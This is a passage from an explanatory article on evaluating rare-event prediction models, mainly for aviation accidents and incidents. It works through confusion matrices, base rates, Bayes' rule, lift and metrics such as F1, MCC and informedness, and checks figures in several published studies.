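In the NTSB data, the rare class is incidents, which are milder than accidents. The US regulation *§ 830.2 Definitions*, in the eCFR, defines an accident much as ICAO does, and an incident as any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". The usual advice for rare events is to favour recall on the rare class and tolerate some false alarms, but this assumes that the rare class is the harmful one, as it is when a model looks for accidents among ordinary flights.

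A "false alarm" in this matrix is therefore an accident that the forest labelled as the less serious event type. SMOTE raised the number of these errors from about 36 to 317, or from one accident in 88 to one in ten. This is almost a ninefold increase, though Sharma and colleagues call it "slight".

Whether that matters depends on how the records are used. If an office sends everything labelled "accident" for a full review and files the rest, 36 accidents would be filed without a full review using the forest before SMOTE, and 317 using the forest after it. If an analyst instead wants to collect incidents because they may show how accidents begin, the forest after SMOTE is much more useful. It finds 236 of the 281 incidents, and the analyst can discard the accidents while reading.

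If labelling an accident as an incident does *k* times as much harm as the opposite error, the total harm is 206 + 36*k* before SMOTE and 45 + 317*k* after it. SMOTE therefore reduces the total only if mislabelling an accident does less than about 57% as much harm as mislabelling an incident (*k* < 161 ÷ 281). That is plausible for the analyst collecting incidents, but not for the office deciding what to review.

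Sharma and colleagues favour recall. They argue that a missed incident may be an emerging hazard, that false negatives in aviation may do more damage than false positives, and that flagged cases deserve review even though they add to analysts' workload. They also say, correctly, that the small loss of accuracy shouldn't count against the models. Their preference for recall would make sense for a model that searches routine operations for warning signs, as in their example of an airline that uses high recall to catch more unstable approaches before one ends in a runway excursion.

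The test does not measure how well the models would do that job. The records include no uneventful flights, and one of the inputs, the type of occurrence, doesn't exist until after the event. A recall of 0.84 is therefore not an estimate of how many unstable approaches a model would find among normal ones. The paper describes its practical implications as a proof of concept and lists as a limitation that the researchers did not study how false positives and false negatives might affect decisions in practice.

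### Checking the other two models

Rebuilding the counts for the SVM and XGBoost shows the same pattern. Most of the false-alarm counts could be off by a few.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVM before SMOTE** | 72 | 209 | 33 | 3,141 | 0.93 |
| **SVM after SMOTE** | 245 | 36 | 383 | 2,791 | 0.88 |
| **XGBoost before SMOTE** | 82 | 199 | 39 | 3,135 | 0.93 |
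| **XGBoost after SMOTE** | 238 | 43 | 315 | 2,859 | 0.90 |

The exercise also reveals several errors. For example, according to the paper's text, the SVM found 82 incidents before SMOTE, which would be a recall of 0.29, but the table gives 0.26, or about 72 or 73 incidents. XGBoost found 82, so that figure was probably copied into the SVM paragraph by mistake.

The text also gives the SVM's accident recall before SMOTE as 0.88, but the table gives 0.99. The table must be right. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two recalls, so it has to lie between them, and 0.93 does not lie between 0.26 and 0.88. The 0.88 is the accident recall after SMOTE.

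The remaining discrepancy affects which model ranks first for incident recall. The table lists XGBoost's recall after SMOTE as 0.88, the highest of the three models, but according to the text it found 238 incidents, a recall of only 0.85. With 281 incidents and 3,174 accidents, no whole-number counts give a recall of 0.88 together with the paper's F1 score of 0.57 and accuracy of 0.90. A count of 238 fits every figure except the recall, so the 0.88 is probably a misprint. In that case, the SVM found the most incidents, though it also mislabelled the most accidents.

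These slips don't change the paper's main result, that SMOTE greatly increased incident recall and slightly reduced accuracy. But they show why a paper should print its counts alongside its scores.

### An accuracy of 96.20 percent without a matrix

Caetano (2023), in *Aviation Accident and Incident Forecasting Combining Occurrence Investigation and Meteorological Data*, reports an accuracy of 96.20 percent from "more than 2.8 million observations". Those observations are entries in tables, not flights or accidents. About 2.6 million are hourly readings from two weather stations, and another 191,828 come from multiplying 6,188 recorded occurrences in Brazil by 31 variables. The model used only the 796 occurrences in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Guarulhos, or 786 after Caetano removed rows with blank fields.

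The model sorts occurrences into three classes, so a full confusion matrix would have nine cells. Caetano doesn't print one, or any recall or precision figures, but does give the class shares for the three cities: 83.44 percent incidents, 9.46 percent accidents and 7.10 percent serious incidents. For 786 occurrences, that is about 656, 74 and 56 cases. These counts are approximate because the printed shares don't match whole numbers of cases. Out of 796 occurrences, 75 accidents would be 9.42 percent and 76 would be 9.55 percent, and a total of 786 fits no better.

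Based on the shares, a baseline that always answers "incident" would be right about 83 percent of the time, so 96.20 percent is a much better result for its task than Sharma's 0.93 was. Caetano held back 20 percent of the cases, or 158, for testing, and 152 correct answers out of 158 is 96.20 percent. The baseline would get about 132 right. The model has evidently learned something that separates the classes.

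Readers can't tell from the accuracy which classes the six errors came from, but they could from a confusion matrix. If the test set had the same mix of classes as the full dataset, it contained about 15 accidents and 11 serious incidents. Recall for accidents could then be anywhere from 60 percent, if the model missed six of the 15, to 100 percent, if it missed none. For serious incidents, recall could be anywhere from 45 to 100 percent.

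Caetano tried five other kinds of model, with accuracies from 70.25 to 90.14 percent. The weakest did worse than the majority rule, and three of the others beat it by less than three points. But some of these figures cannot have come from a single test on 158 cases. A decision tree scored 85.21 percent, for example, but 134 correct answers would give 84.81 percent and 135 would give 85.44. Caetano may have used different test sets or averaged several runs, so the ranking is less certain than the two decimal places suggest. Caetano also compares the paper's 96.20 percent with published accuracies for different problems, such as 79 percent for predicting which runway exit an aircraft will take. Those problems have their own baselines, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

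Caetano concludes that the paper's variables can forecast accidents and incidents with more than 96 percent accuracy. The data support a narrower claim, that the model can usually classify the type of occurrence once something has gone wrong. Caetano sensibly excluded damage and fatalities from the inputs, and suggests adding safe flights in future work. By Caetano's count, Brazil had 18.2 million aircraft movements over the period, and the 6,188 occurrences amount to about 0.03 percent of them. With all the safe flights included, the majority rule would be about 99.97 percent accurate by predicting that every flight is safe.

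## Working out precision at the accident rate in service

Adding the safe flights to a test also lowers the model's precision, usually by a great deal, because every safe flight is another chance of a false alarm. A buyer therefore can't use the precision measured on a test set of accidents and a modest number of safe flights to estimate how often alarms will be right in service. The buyer can calculate that from the model's recall, its false-alarm rate and the base rate of accidents in service.

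### One year of airline flights

Take an imaginary model with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and run it on the 38.7 million flights and 51 accidents that IATA counted in 2025. It catches 0.90 × 51, or about 46, of the accidents. It also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the 38,699,949 flights that had no accident:

| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 46 | 387,000 | 387,046 |
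| **No alarm** | 5 | 38,312,949 | 38,312,954 |
| **Total** | 51 | 38,699,949 | 38,700,000 |

precision = 46 ÷ 387,046 = 0.012%

About one alarm in 8,400 comes before an accident. Accuracy is 99.0 percent, well below the majority rule's 99.99987 percent.

An airline with 500,000 flights a year would get about 14 alarms a day. At the average accident rate, roughly one alarm every 20 months would correctly predict an accident.

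### Bayes' rule and the odds form

The number of flights doesn't affect the result. With *N* flights, the hits are recall × base rate × *N*, and the false alarms are false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × *N*. Dividing the hits by all the alarms cancels *N*:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

This is Bayes' rule. It turns the chance of an alarm given an accident, which a test can measure, into the chance of an accident given an alarm, which the user wants to know. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the same formula and note that precision falls towards zero as the event gets rarer, unless the false-alarm rate is extremely small. They count aviation safety among the fields with rare events, but describe "rare" as a base rate of perhaps 1 to 15 percent. Airline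 accidents are about 7,600 times rarer than a 1 percent event.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the hits by the false alarms gives

odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the positive likelihood ratio. For the imaginary model it is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. The odds of an accident before any alarm are 51 to 38,699,949, or about 1 to 759,000. An alarm multiplies these odds by 90, to about 1 to 8,400.

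For half of the alarms to be correct, recall divided by the false-alarm rate would have to be 759,000. With a recall of 90 percent, that means a false-alarm rate of about 1.2 in a million, or only 46 false alarms among all the airline flights in the world in a year. Confirming such a rate would take a test with millions of safe flights. Halving the false-alarm rate would double the model's precision, but better recall would hardly help. If the model caught all 51 accidents and still had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, its precision would rise only from 0.012 to 0.013 percent.

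Multiplying the odds by a second model's likelihood ratio is correct only if the two models err independently, and models trained on similar data rarely do. If their errors were independent, a second alarm on the same flight with a likelihood ratio of 90 would shorten the odds of 1 to 8,400 to about 1 to 94.

Computer security researchers have met the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000, about 15 times the airline accident rate. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Cutting recall from 100 to 70 percent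 at the lower false-alarm rate reduced the share of real alarms only from 67 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor for such systems.

The mistake continued after the warning. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and surveyed their authors. Of those who replied, 77 percent agreed that security researchers often neglect the base rate when they interpret results in their papers.

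### Converting a test result to service

Developers often build test sets with far more events than service would supply, for the good reason that a realistic sample would contain almost none. Precision from such a set describes the set. The table keeps the imaginary model's recall at 90 percent and its false-alarm rate at 1 percent, and changes only the base rate:

| Cases | Base rate | False alarms per hit | Precision | Accuracy |
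|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Enriched test set | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Enriched test set | 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| Runway incursions, US 2024, per takeoff or landing | 1 in 34,000 | 377 | 0.26% | 99.0% |
| Accidents, IATA 2025, per flight | 1 in 760,000 | 8,400 | 0.012% | 99.0% |
| Fatal accidents, ICAO 2025, per departure | 1 in 9.5 million | 106,000 | 0.0009% | 99.0% |

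Accuracy rises slightly from the top of the table to the bottom, while precision falls sharply. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.9 percent precision for a model that would raise 8,400 false alarms in service for every correct one.

To convert a test result:

1. Calculate recall and the false-alarm rate from the four counts, using every case in the test set.
2. Find the base rate in service for the same event and the same unit. A model that scores approaches needs the number of accidents per approach.
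3. Convert the base rate to odds and multiply by recall ÷ false-alarm rate.
4. Convert the result back to a probability, which is odds ÷ (1 + odds). That is the precision to expect.
5. Multiply recall by the expected number of events, and the false-alarm rate by the expected number of non-events, to get the year's hits and false alarms.

If a paper reports only precision and class totals, you can still work out the odds that an alarm in service is right. They equal the odds that an alarm in the test was right, multiplied by the odds of the event in service and divided by the odds of the event in the test set. In the balanced set, the odds are 90 to 1 that an alarm is right and 1 to 1 for the event. Multiplying 90 by 1 in 759,000 gives 1 to 8,400 again.

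Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, argue that a developer should keep every test case and always adjust precision to the real base rate by formula, because discarding cases to reach a chosen base rate adds error. Brabec and Machlica had changed their minds since 2018, when they recommended in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* that the test set match the real distribution as closely as possible, with adjustment by formula when that wasn't practical.

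They demonstrated this with a neural network that picks out photographs of agamas, a kind of lizard, from a collection in which one image in 1,000 shows one. To estimate precision at a base rate of one in 100, they randomly discarded most of the images without agamas, and repeated this 30 times. Each reduced set still held 5,000 images, but the estimates varied considerably between sets. The formula gave a single estimate from all the data.

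The case against matching the test set to the real rate is even stronger for accidents, because a test set of a million flights would contain only one or two. If it contained one, the measured recall could only be 0 or 100 percent.

### The Montreal road collisions

Hébert, Guédon and colleagues (2019) carried out the whole conversion on their own model in *High-Resolution Road Vehicle Collision Prediction for the City of Montreal*. Each case was one stretch of road between two intersections during one hour. The island of Montreal has 44,111 such stretches, which makes 386 million cases a year. It averages 22,414 collisions a year, so the base rate was 0.0058 percent, or one in about 17,000. This is about 44 times the rate of airline accidents per flight.

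The researchers kept all the usable collision records but only a random 0.1 percent of the hours without a collision, which left about 17 non-collisions for each collision. They trained the model on four years of data and tested it on the next two. Recall was 85 percent, the false-alarm rate 13 percent and precision 28 percent.

That precision depends on the sampling. For every 28 hits in the test there were 72 false alarms, and each sampled non-collision stood for 1,000 real ones. Restoring them turns the 72 into 72,000:

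28 ÷ (28 + 72,000) = 0.04%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and so do Hébert and colleagues. In an average hour, the model would flag about 5,700 of the 44,111 stretches of road, and about two of the flagged stretches would have a collision.

The paper states that a precision of 0.04 percent would be unsatisfactory for predicting individual collisions, but its aim was to find the times and places where the risk is well above average. The abstract gives the 85 and 13 percent figures and leaves out the 0.04 percent, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily suppose that most alarms are right.

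### When recall and the false-alarm rate change too

The conversion assumes that only the base rate differs between the test and service. Recall must be measured on accidents like those that will happen in service, and the false-alarm rate on safe flights like those the airline will operate. Hébert and colleagues state this assumption for their own estimate. Their random sample of all road-hours makes the assumption reasonable, at least while traffic and roads stay much the same.

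Test sets that combine two sources are more doubtful. Arp and colleagues tested detectors of malicious Android apps on two sets, each with 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious ones. The malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in the first set and from Google Play in the second. One detector's recall fell from 96 percent on the first set to 85 percent on the second, and its scores imply that its false-alarm rate roughly doubled, from about 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Both sets had the same base rate, so adjusting for the base rate could not have predicted the drop in recall. The address of the Google Play store was among the detector's five most useful clues to a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from.

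An aviation developer could easily repeat this by taking accidents from a worldwide database and safe flights from one airline's recorders. The model might learn to tell that airline from the others and raise few alarms on the airline's flights, including the dangerous ones.

Medical researchers call a related problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study that compares infected patients at a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a recall of 97 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. With a base rate of 10 percent, a positive result would be right 78 percent of the time. In the general population, where many people are only mildly ill or have a similar condition, recall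 is 72 percent and the false-alarm rate is 8 percent, so a positive result is right only half the time at the same base rate.

Safe flights vary in the same way. Suppose the imaginary model has its 1 percent false-alarm rate in good weather but a 20 percent rate in bad weather, and that bad weather affects one flight in 20. A test using only good-weather flights would give a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In service, the rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 2 percent, and precision would be about half what the buyer expected.

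The estimate of precision can also be too low. A test set of accidents and incidents, such as Sharma's NTSB records, contains unusually difficult negatives, and the model might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary flights. With accidents as the positive class, Sharma's random forest after SMOTE had a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Putting those figures into the formula with IATA's base rate gives one accident per 135,000 alarms. That result is meaningless, because the 16 percent applies only to incidents. A buyer needs a new test on ordinary flights.

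### Lift

An alarm that is wrong 8,400 times for each time it is right can still be informative. The flights that the imaginary model flags have an accident rate of one in 8,400, compared with one in 760,000 for all flights. They are 90 times as risky as average, and this multiple is the model's lift:

lift = precision ÷ base rate = recall ÷ share of cases flagged

The second form is often quicker. The model flags 1 percent of flights and catches 90 percent of accidents, so its lift is 90. When accidents are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of flights flagged nearly equals the false-alarm rate, and lift nearly equals the likelihood ratio.

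Half the cases in a balanced test set are events, so even a perfect model has a lift of only 2. Lift therefore needs converting as much as precision does. The Montreal model's lift was about 5 on the test set and would be about 6.5 at the real collision rate, though Hébert and colleagues give that second lift as 6.

Aviation has had flags like this for decades. van Es (2005), in *Running out of runway*, a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examined 400 accidents between 1970 and 2004 in which an airliner ran off the far end of the runway after landing. Working from about 796 million landings, he estimated how common each risk factor was in landings that ended safely. Treating each factor as an alarm gives these results:

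| Factor | Share of landings flagged | Recall | Lift | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchdown far along the runway | 2.0% | 53% | 26 | 55 |
| Excess approach speed | 1.0% | 28% | 28 | 38 |
| Too high on approach | 0.3% | 7% | 25 | 26 |
| Tailwind of 5 knots or more | 3.0% | 12% | 4 | 5 |

Only about one long landing in 75,000 ended in an overrun accident, but pilots still need to pay attention to where they touch down.

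The last column is the risk ratio, van Es's measure, which compares flagged landings with unflagged ones. Lift compares flagged landings with all landings. The two can differ widely when a flag catches most of the events, because the unflagged cases are then much safer than average. Long landings are clearly the worst factor on the list by risk ratio, but excess speed is slightly worse by lift. The imaginary accident model has a lift of 90 and a risk ratio of about 890, so a buyer who hears "890 times the risk" should ask whether the seller is comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones or with all cases.

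Excess speed and long landings also overlap. Excess speed occurred in 79 of the 211 overruns that followed a long landing, and van Es explains that an aircraft arriving too fast tends to float before it touches down. Multiplying the two lifts would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

These figures also depend heavily on the count of safe landings, which van Es took partly from the flight data of a few airlines and describes as rough. A later report from the same laboratory, NLR (2010), put long landings at 1 to 2 percent of landings, which gives a risk ratio between 31 and 63. Van Es adds that an association doesn't prove a cause.

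A predictor can easily get a high lift by flagging very few landings. According to NLR, hard landings make up 0.02 percent of all landings but 12 percent of those in which the aircraft veers off the side of the runway. That is a lift of about 600, but someone who watched only for hard landings would miss 88 percent of the veer-offs. The warning also comes very late, since a hard touchdown may itself break the landing gear.

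With hindsight, it is even easier to find a rule with a high lift, without any machine learning. In IATA's 2025 figures, turboprops from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had 64.86 accidents per million flights. A rule that flagged all those flights would have had a lift of 49. But that rate comes from four accidents, and these turboprops had none in 2024, when the rule's lift would have been zero. A developer should choose the rule on one period and measure its lift on another. It also helps to check how much of a model's lift a simple rule could match, such as flagging all turboprops, which had a lift of 3 in 2025.

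### When relative risk is enough

A safety department needs only lift when it has already decided how many flights to review and just has to choose which ones. Suppose an airline's analysts can review 5,000 of its 500,000 flights a year. If they choose at random, they will review 1 percent of the flights that are heading for an accident or have the same warning signs. If they choose the flights that the imaginary model flags, they will review 90 percent of them for the same work. These percentages would be the same if accidents were ten times rarer.

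An airline needs to know the absolute risk as well as the relative risk when each alarm causes disruption, such as a delay or a diversion. A lift of 90 means one accident per 8,400 alarms at IATA's accident rate, and one per 106,000 at ICAO's rate for fatal accidents. Which actions such a risk would justify depends on how much disruption and expense they cause and how much harm they prevent.

Psychiatrists have debated this for models that predict suicide. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to critics who dismiss these models for low precision alone. They cite an economic analysis of US primary care in which safety planning and telephone calls were worth their cost if at least 0.07 percent of the flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. For a course of therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 0.2 percent. *Complex modeling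 with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* also supports using such models to direct low-risk help and scarce therapists, but rules out relying on them for coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds.

Hébert and colleagues had no traffic counts, and by far the most important input to their model was the number of earlier collisions on the same stretch of road. They acknowledge that this number partly reflects how many vehicles use the road, so some of the model's lift may come from finding busy roads. Predicting collisions per road is fine for deciding where to station an ambulance, but an individual driver on a flagged road may be in no more danger than usual.

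## Choosing a summary measure

A developer comparing twenty models usually wants one number to rank them by. Neither recall nor precision is enough alone, because a model can get perfect recall by flagging every flight and may get perfect precision by flagging only the one or two most obvious cases. Summary measures combine the counts so that a model can't score well by sacrificing one for the other. But they weigh hits against false alarms very differently, and when events are rare, the choice of measure can determine which model ranks first.

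### Measures built from the four counts

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-events that the model correctly leaves unflagged. Each class counts for half of the score, however few cases it has, so the majority rule gets 0.5 instead of 0.9999987.

Class-weighted accuracy is ordinary accuracy with a weight on each case. The usual weights are inversely proportional to class size, so at IATA's 2025 rate one accident counts as much as 759,000 safe flights. Each class then accounts for half of the score, which makes the result the same as balanced accuracy. Other weights give a different measure, so readers need to know the weights to interpret the score.

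Informedness is Peirce's score, recall minus the false-alarm rate. The share of non-events left unflagged is one minus the false-alarm rate, so

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2 = (1 + informedness) ÷ 2

The two measures therefore always rank models in the same order. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the same identity. They illustrate informedness with an unprepared student taking a yes-or-no exam. If the student copies a quarter of the answers from the professor's desk and guesses the rest, the informedness is about 0.25, regardless of how many of the correct answers are "yes".

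The F1 score, as a harmonic mean, stays close to the smaller of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 doesn't count true negatives, so adding safe flights to the test set changes F1 only if the model flags some of them. In practice the model always flags some, so F1 falls as accidents get rarer.

Many papers report a "weighted" F1 instead. This is the average of two F1 scores, one with each class treated as positive, weighted by the number of cases in each class. When events are rare, almost all the weight falls on the non-events, so weighted F1 misleads in the same way as accuracy. Finley's tornado forecasts have a weighted F1 of 0.971, while forecasting "no tornado" every time gets 0.973. In Sharma's random forest, F1 for incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.57 with SMOTE, but weighted F1 fell slightly, from 0.916 to 0.910.

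The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary statistical correlation between predictions and outcomes, with each written as 0 or 1:

(hits × correct negatives − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct negatives + false alarms) × (correct negatives + misses)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. For the majority rule, which always predicts "no accident", the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, but Chicco and Jurman (2020) show in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that 0 is a sensible value in this case. They favor the coefficient mainly because it uses all four counts in the confusion matrix and is high only if the model does well on both classes.

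The Matthews correlation coefficient's advantage over F1 shrinks when events are rare. Nearly every unflagged case is then a non-event, and a model that raises few alarms leaves nearly every non-event unflagged. Two of the four rates that the coefficient combines are therefore close to 1, and the coefficient is roughly the geometric mean of the other two, precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean. Finley's forecasts score 0.38 on the coefficient and 0.37 on F1.

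A paper should say whether its F1 score is for one class or an average over both, as an aviation study shows. *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Siow, 2025) classified 475 investigated occurrences as incidents or serious incidents, in a ratio of about 60 to 40. Over 100 runs, the best model averaged an accuracy of 0.77, an F1 of 0.78 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.51. With serious incidents as the positive class, that accuracy and F1 would require more correctly identified serious incidents than the data contained. With incidents as the positive class, they would give a Matthews coefficient of about 0.59, not the reported 0.51. The F1 of 0.78 is therefore probably an average over both classes.

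### Areas under two curves

All of these measures need a threshold. If a model returns a score, a developer can instead try every threshold and plot the results.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The area depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the area unchanged.

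The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A common way to estimate the area under it is to go down the list of cases ranked by predicted risk, record the precision at each actual event, and average those values. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.05 is very poor on a balanced test set but may be very good for a rare event.

### One model at two base rates

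The table shows summary measures for the model from the previous section, which has a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The base rate of 1 in 12 is about the share of incidents in Sharma's data, and 1 in 760,000 is IATA's accident rate. Calculating the two areas under curves requires a full set of model scores, so those rows assume that the scores for events and non-events follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and that one threshold gives the model's recall and false-alarm rate.

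| Measure | Model at 1 in 12 | Model at 1 in 760,000 | Majority rule at 1 in 760,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.999999 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.999998 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.5 |
| Informedness | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.000001 |

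Balanced accuracy, informedness and the ROC area stay the same in both columns because they depend only on recall and the false-alarm rate, each of which is calculated within a single class. F1, the Matthews coefficient and the precision-recall area fall sharply in the second column because all three depend on precision. The model separates events from non-events equally well in both columns, but in the second it raises 8,400 false alarms for every hit, which the informedness of 0.89 does not reflect.

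Like precision, an F1 score or Matthews coefficient from an enriched test set therefore needs converting before it describes performance in service. A low value can also be much better than guessing. This model's Matthews coefficient is only 0.01, yet the flights it flags have 90 times the average accident risk. A precision-recall area of 0.07 is about 50,000 times what guessing would achieve.

### How many false alarms one more hit is worth

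Every measure built from the counts sets how many extra false alarms cancel out one extra hit, although papers rarely mention this. With accuracy, one extra false alarm cancels out one extra hit.

Each additional hit raises informedness by 1 ÷ (number of events), and each additional false alarm lowers it by 1 ÷ (number of non-events). One hit therefore offsets as many false alarms as there are non-events per event. A developer who sets the threshold to maximise informedness would accept only one additional false alarm to catch one more accident on a balanced test set, but up to 759,000 at the airline accident rate.

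Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to maximising informedness because doing so gives equal weight to recall and the share of non-events left unflagged, which amounts to raising an alarm whenever a case is riskier than average. They argue that the threshold should instead be based on the consequences of each error.

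The number of false alarms that one extra hit can offset depends on the model's current F1. F1 equals twice the hits divided by the sum of alarms and events. One more alarm adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. It therefore raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. If F1 is 0.40, an extra alarm must be more than 20 percent likely to be right, which means fewer than four false alarms per extra hit.

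### The US Army's simulations

The US Army had been using machine learning to find faults in helicopter gearboxes from their vibration, and its engineers had come to prefer informedness for choosing among tens of thousands of models. Wade, Wilson and colleagues (2018), a team from the Army and Honeywell Aerospace, examined that choice in *Validating Machine-learned Diagnostic Classifiers in Safety Critical Applications with Imbalanced Populations*. They ran two simulations to test what happens when developers set thresholds by different measures.

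The simulation used zombies and humans in place of faulty and healthy gearboxes, and a diagnostic test gave each subject a score. Zombies' scores followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Humans' scores followed a Rayleigh distribution with a scale of 3, which starts at zero and has a long right tail, so some humans scored as high as a typical zombie. The program drew a sample and found a separate threshold to maximise each of four measures (accuracy, class-weighted accuracy, informedness and F1). It recorded the resulting confusion matrices and repeated the process 1,000 times for each setting.

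The first simulation varied the ratio of humans to zombies from 499:1 to 1:1. At 1:1, all four measures led to a recall of about 0.96 and an error rate of about 5 percent. As humans became more common, the accuracy and F1 thresholds rose, so more zombies went undetected. Under F1, recall was below 0.9 whenever there were more than about five humans for every four zombies.

The second simulation held the ratio at 499:1 and increased the sample from 1,000 to 72,000 subjects. The table converts the reported rates into counts for the sample of 72,000, which contains 144 zombies. Wade and colleagues give the false-alarm rate only as 0.001 under F1 and nearly zero under accuracy, so the false-alarm counts in those rows come from the two score distributions.

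| Threshold maximises | Recall | Zombies found | False alarms | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness or class-weighted accuracy | 0.96 | 138 | 4,300 | 31 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 60 | 97 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 24 | 14 | 0.6 |

Wade and colleagues conclude that informedness and weighted accuracy are better than F1 and accuracy for safety-critical maintenance, mainly because the threshold chosen with them depends little on the ratio of healthy to faulty parts, which engineers often don't know. They also prefer a measure that errs towards catching faults.

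Both reasons are sound, but neither takes into account the 31 false alarms per hit. With 499 humans per zombie, a false-alarm rate of 0.06 gives about 30 false alarms (499 × 0.06) for every 0.96 hits, so only 3 percent of the alarms are right. The preference was easier to defend for the gearboxes, where the data had 35 healthy examples per faulty one. The same recall and false-alarm rate would give about two false alarms per hit for the gearboxes, and about 47,000 at the airline accident rate. A threshold that doesn't depend on the base rate is convenient for an engineer who doesn't know that rate, but the base rate still affects how many false alarms the crew must answer for each hit.

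The paper also calls the 1:1 threshold correct. With 499 humans per zombie, that is true only if missing a zombie is as bad as 499 false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable when the aim is to prevent human extinction. For a gearbox, the right weighting depends on what an unnecessary inspection costs and what a failure in flight would do.

To choose a real gearbox model, the Army team used informedness to reduce about 10,000 candidates to 15, then judged those 15 against separate requirements for recall and the false-alarm rate. This is better than maximising any single measure, because someone has to decide explicitly how many false alarms are tolerable.

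### An impossible difference between two measures

Wade and colleagues also report that informedness does slightly better than weighted accuracy when the imbalance is severe. Their formula for weighted accuracy is the same as the one for balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + informedness) ÷ 2, so weighted accuracy and informedness should pick the same threshold from any given sample.

In the smallest samples, informedness and weighted accuracy led to different thresholds. Average recall was 1.0 with the informedness threshold and 0.59 with the weighted accuracy threshold, while the false-alarm rate was about 0.02 for both. Balanced accuracy was therefore 0.99 for the first and 0.785 for the second, so a program maximizing balanced accuracy would have chosen the informedness threshold. Ties can't explain the gap, because tied thresholds would have equal scores.

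The appendix contains a similar contradiction. In its reported results, the two methods reach the same weighted accuracy but differ in informedness at severe imbalance, which is impossible under the printed formulas.

The most likely explanation is a difference in the code. A sample of 1,000 subjects at 499:1 contains only two zombies. If the program set the threshold exactly at the lower zombie's score, and one method counted only scores strictly above it, that method would miss that zombie and lose half its recall, with almost no change in false alarms. The effect would shrink as the number of zombies grew, and the two methods do converge in large samples. This is a guess, since the paper gives no explanation. Either way, the result doesn't justify preferring informedness to balanced accuracy.

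### The dispute over the best measure

Researchers still disagree about which measure to use for rare events, and each camp has a reasonable case for some purpose.

Chicco and Jurman recommend the Matthews coefficient over F1 and accuracy whenever the threshold is fixed. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they argue it should also replace the ROC area as the standard measure for yes-or-no predictions.

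Chicco and colleagues' earlier paper with Tötsch gives the best reasons for caution about the Matthews coefficient. One example has 100 hits, 1 miss, 5,000 false alarms and 94,900 correct negatives. Informedness is 0.94. The Matthews coefficient is only 0.136, although a positive result makes the event 19 times as likely. Chicco and colleagues warn readers not to mistake such a low coefficient for a sign of guesswork. In another example, model A has a recall of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, while model B has 80 and 20 percent, so B is better on both measures. But if A is tested on a balanced set and B on a set with 5 percent events, A gets the higher coefficient, 0.4 to 0.3.

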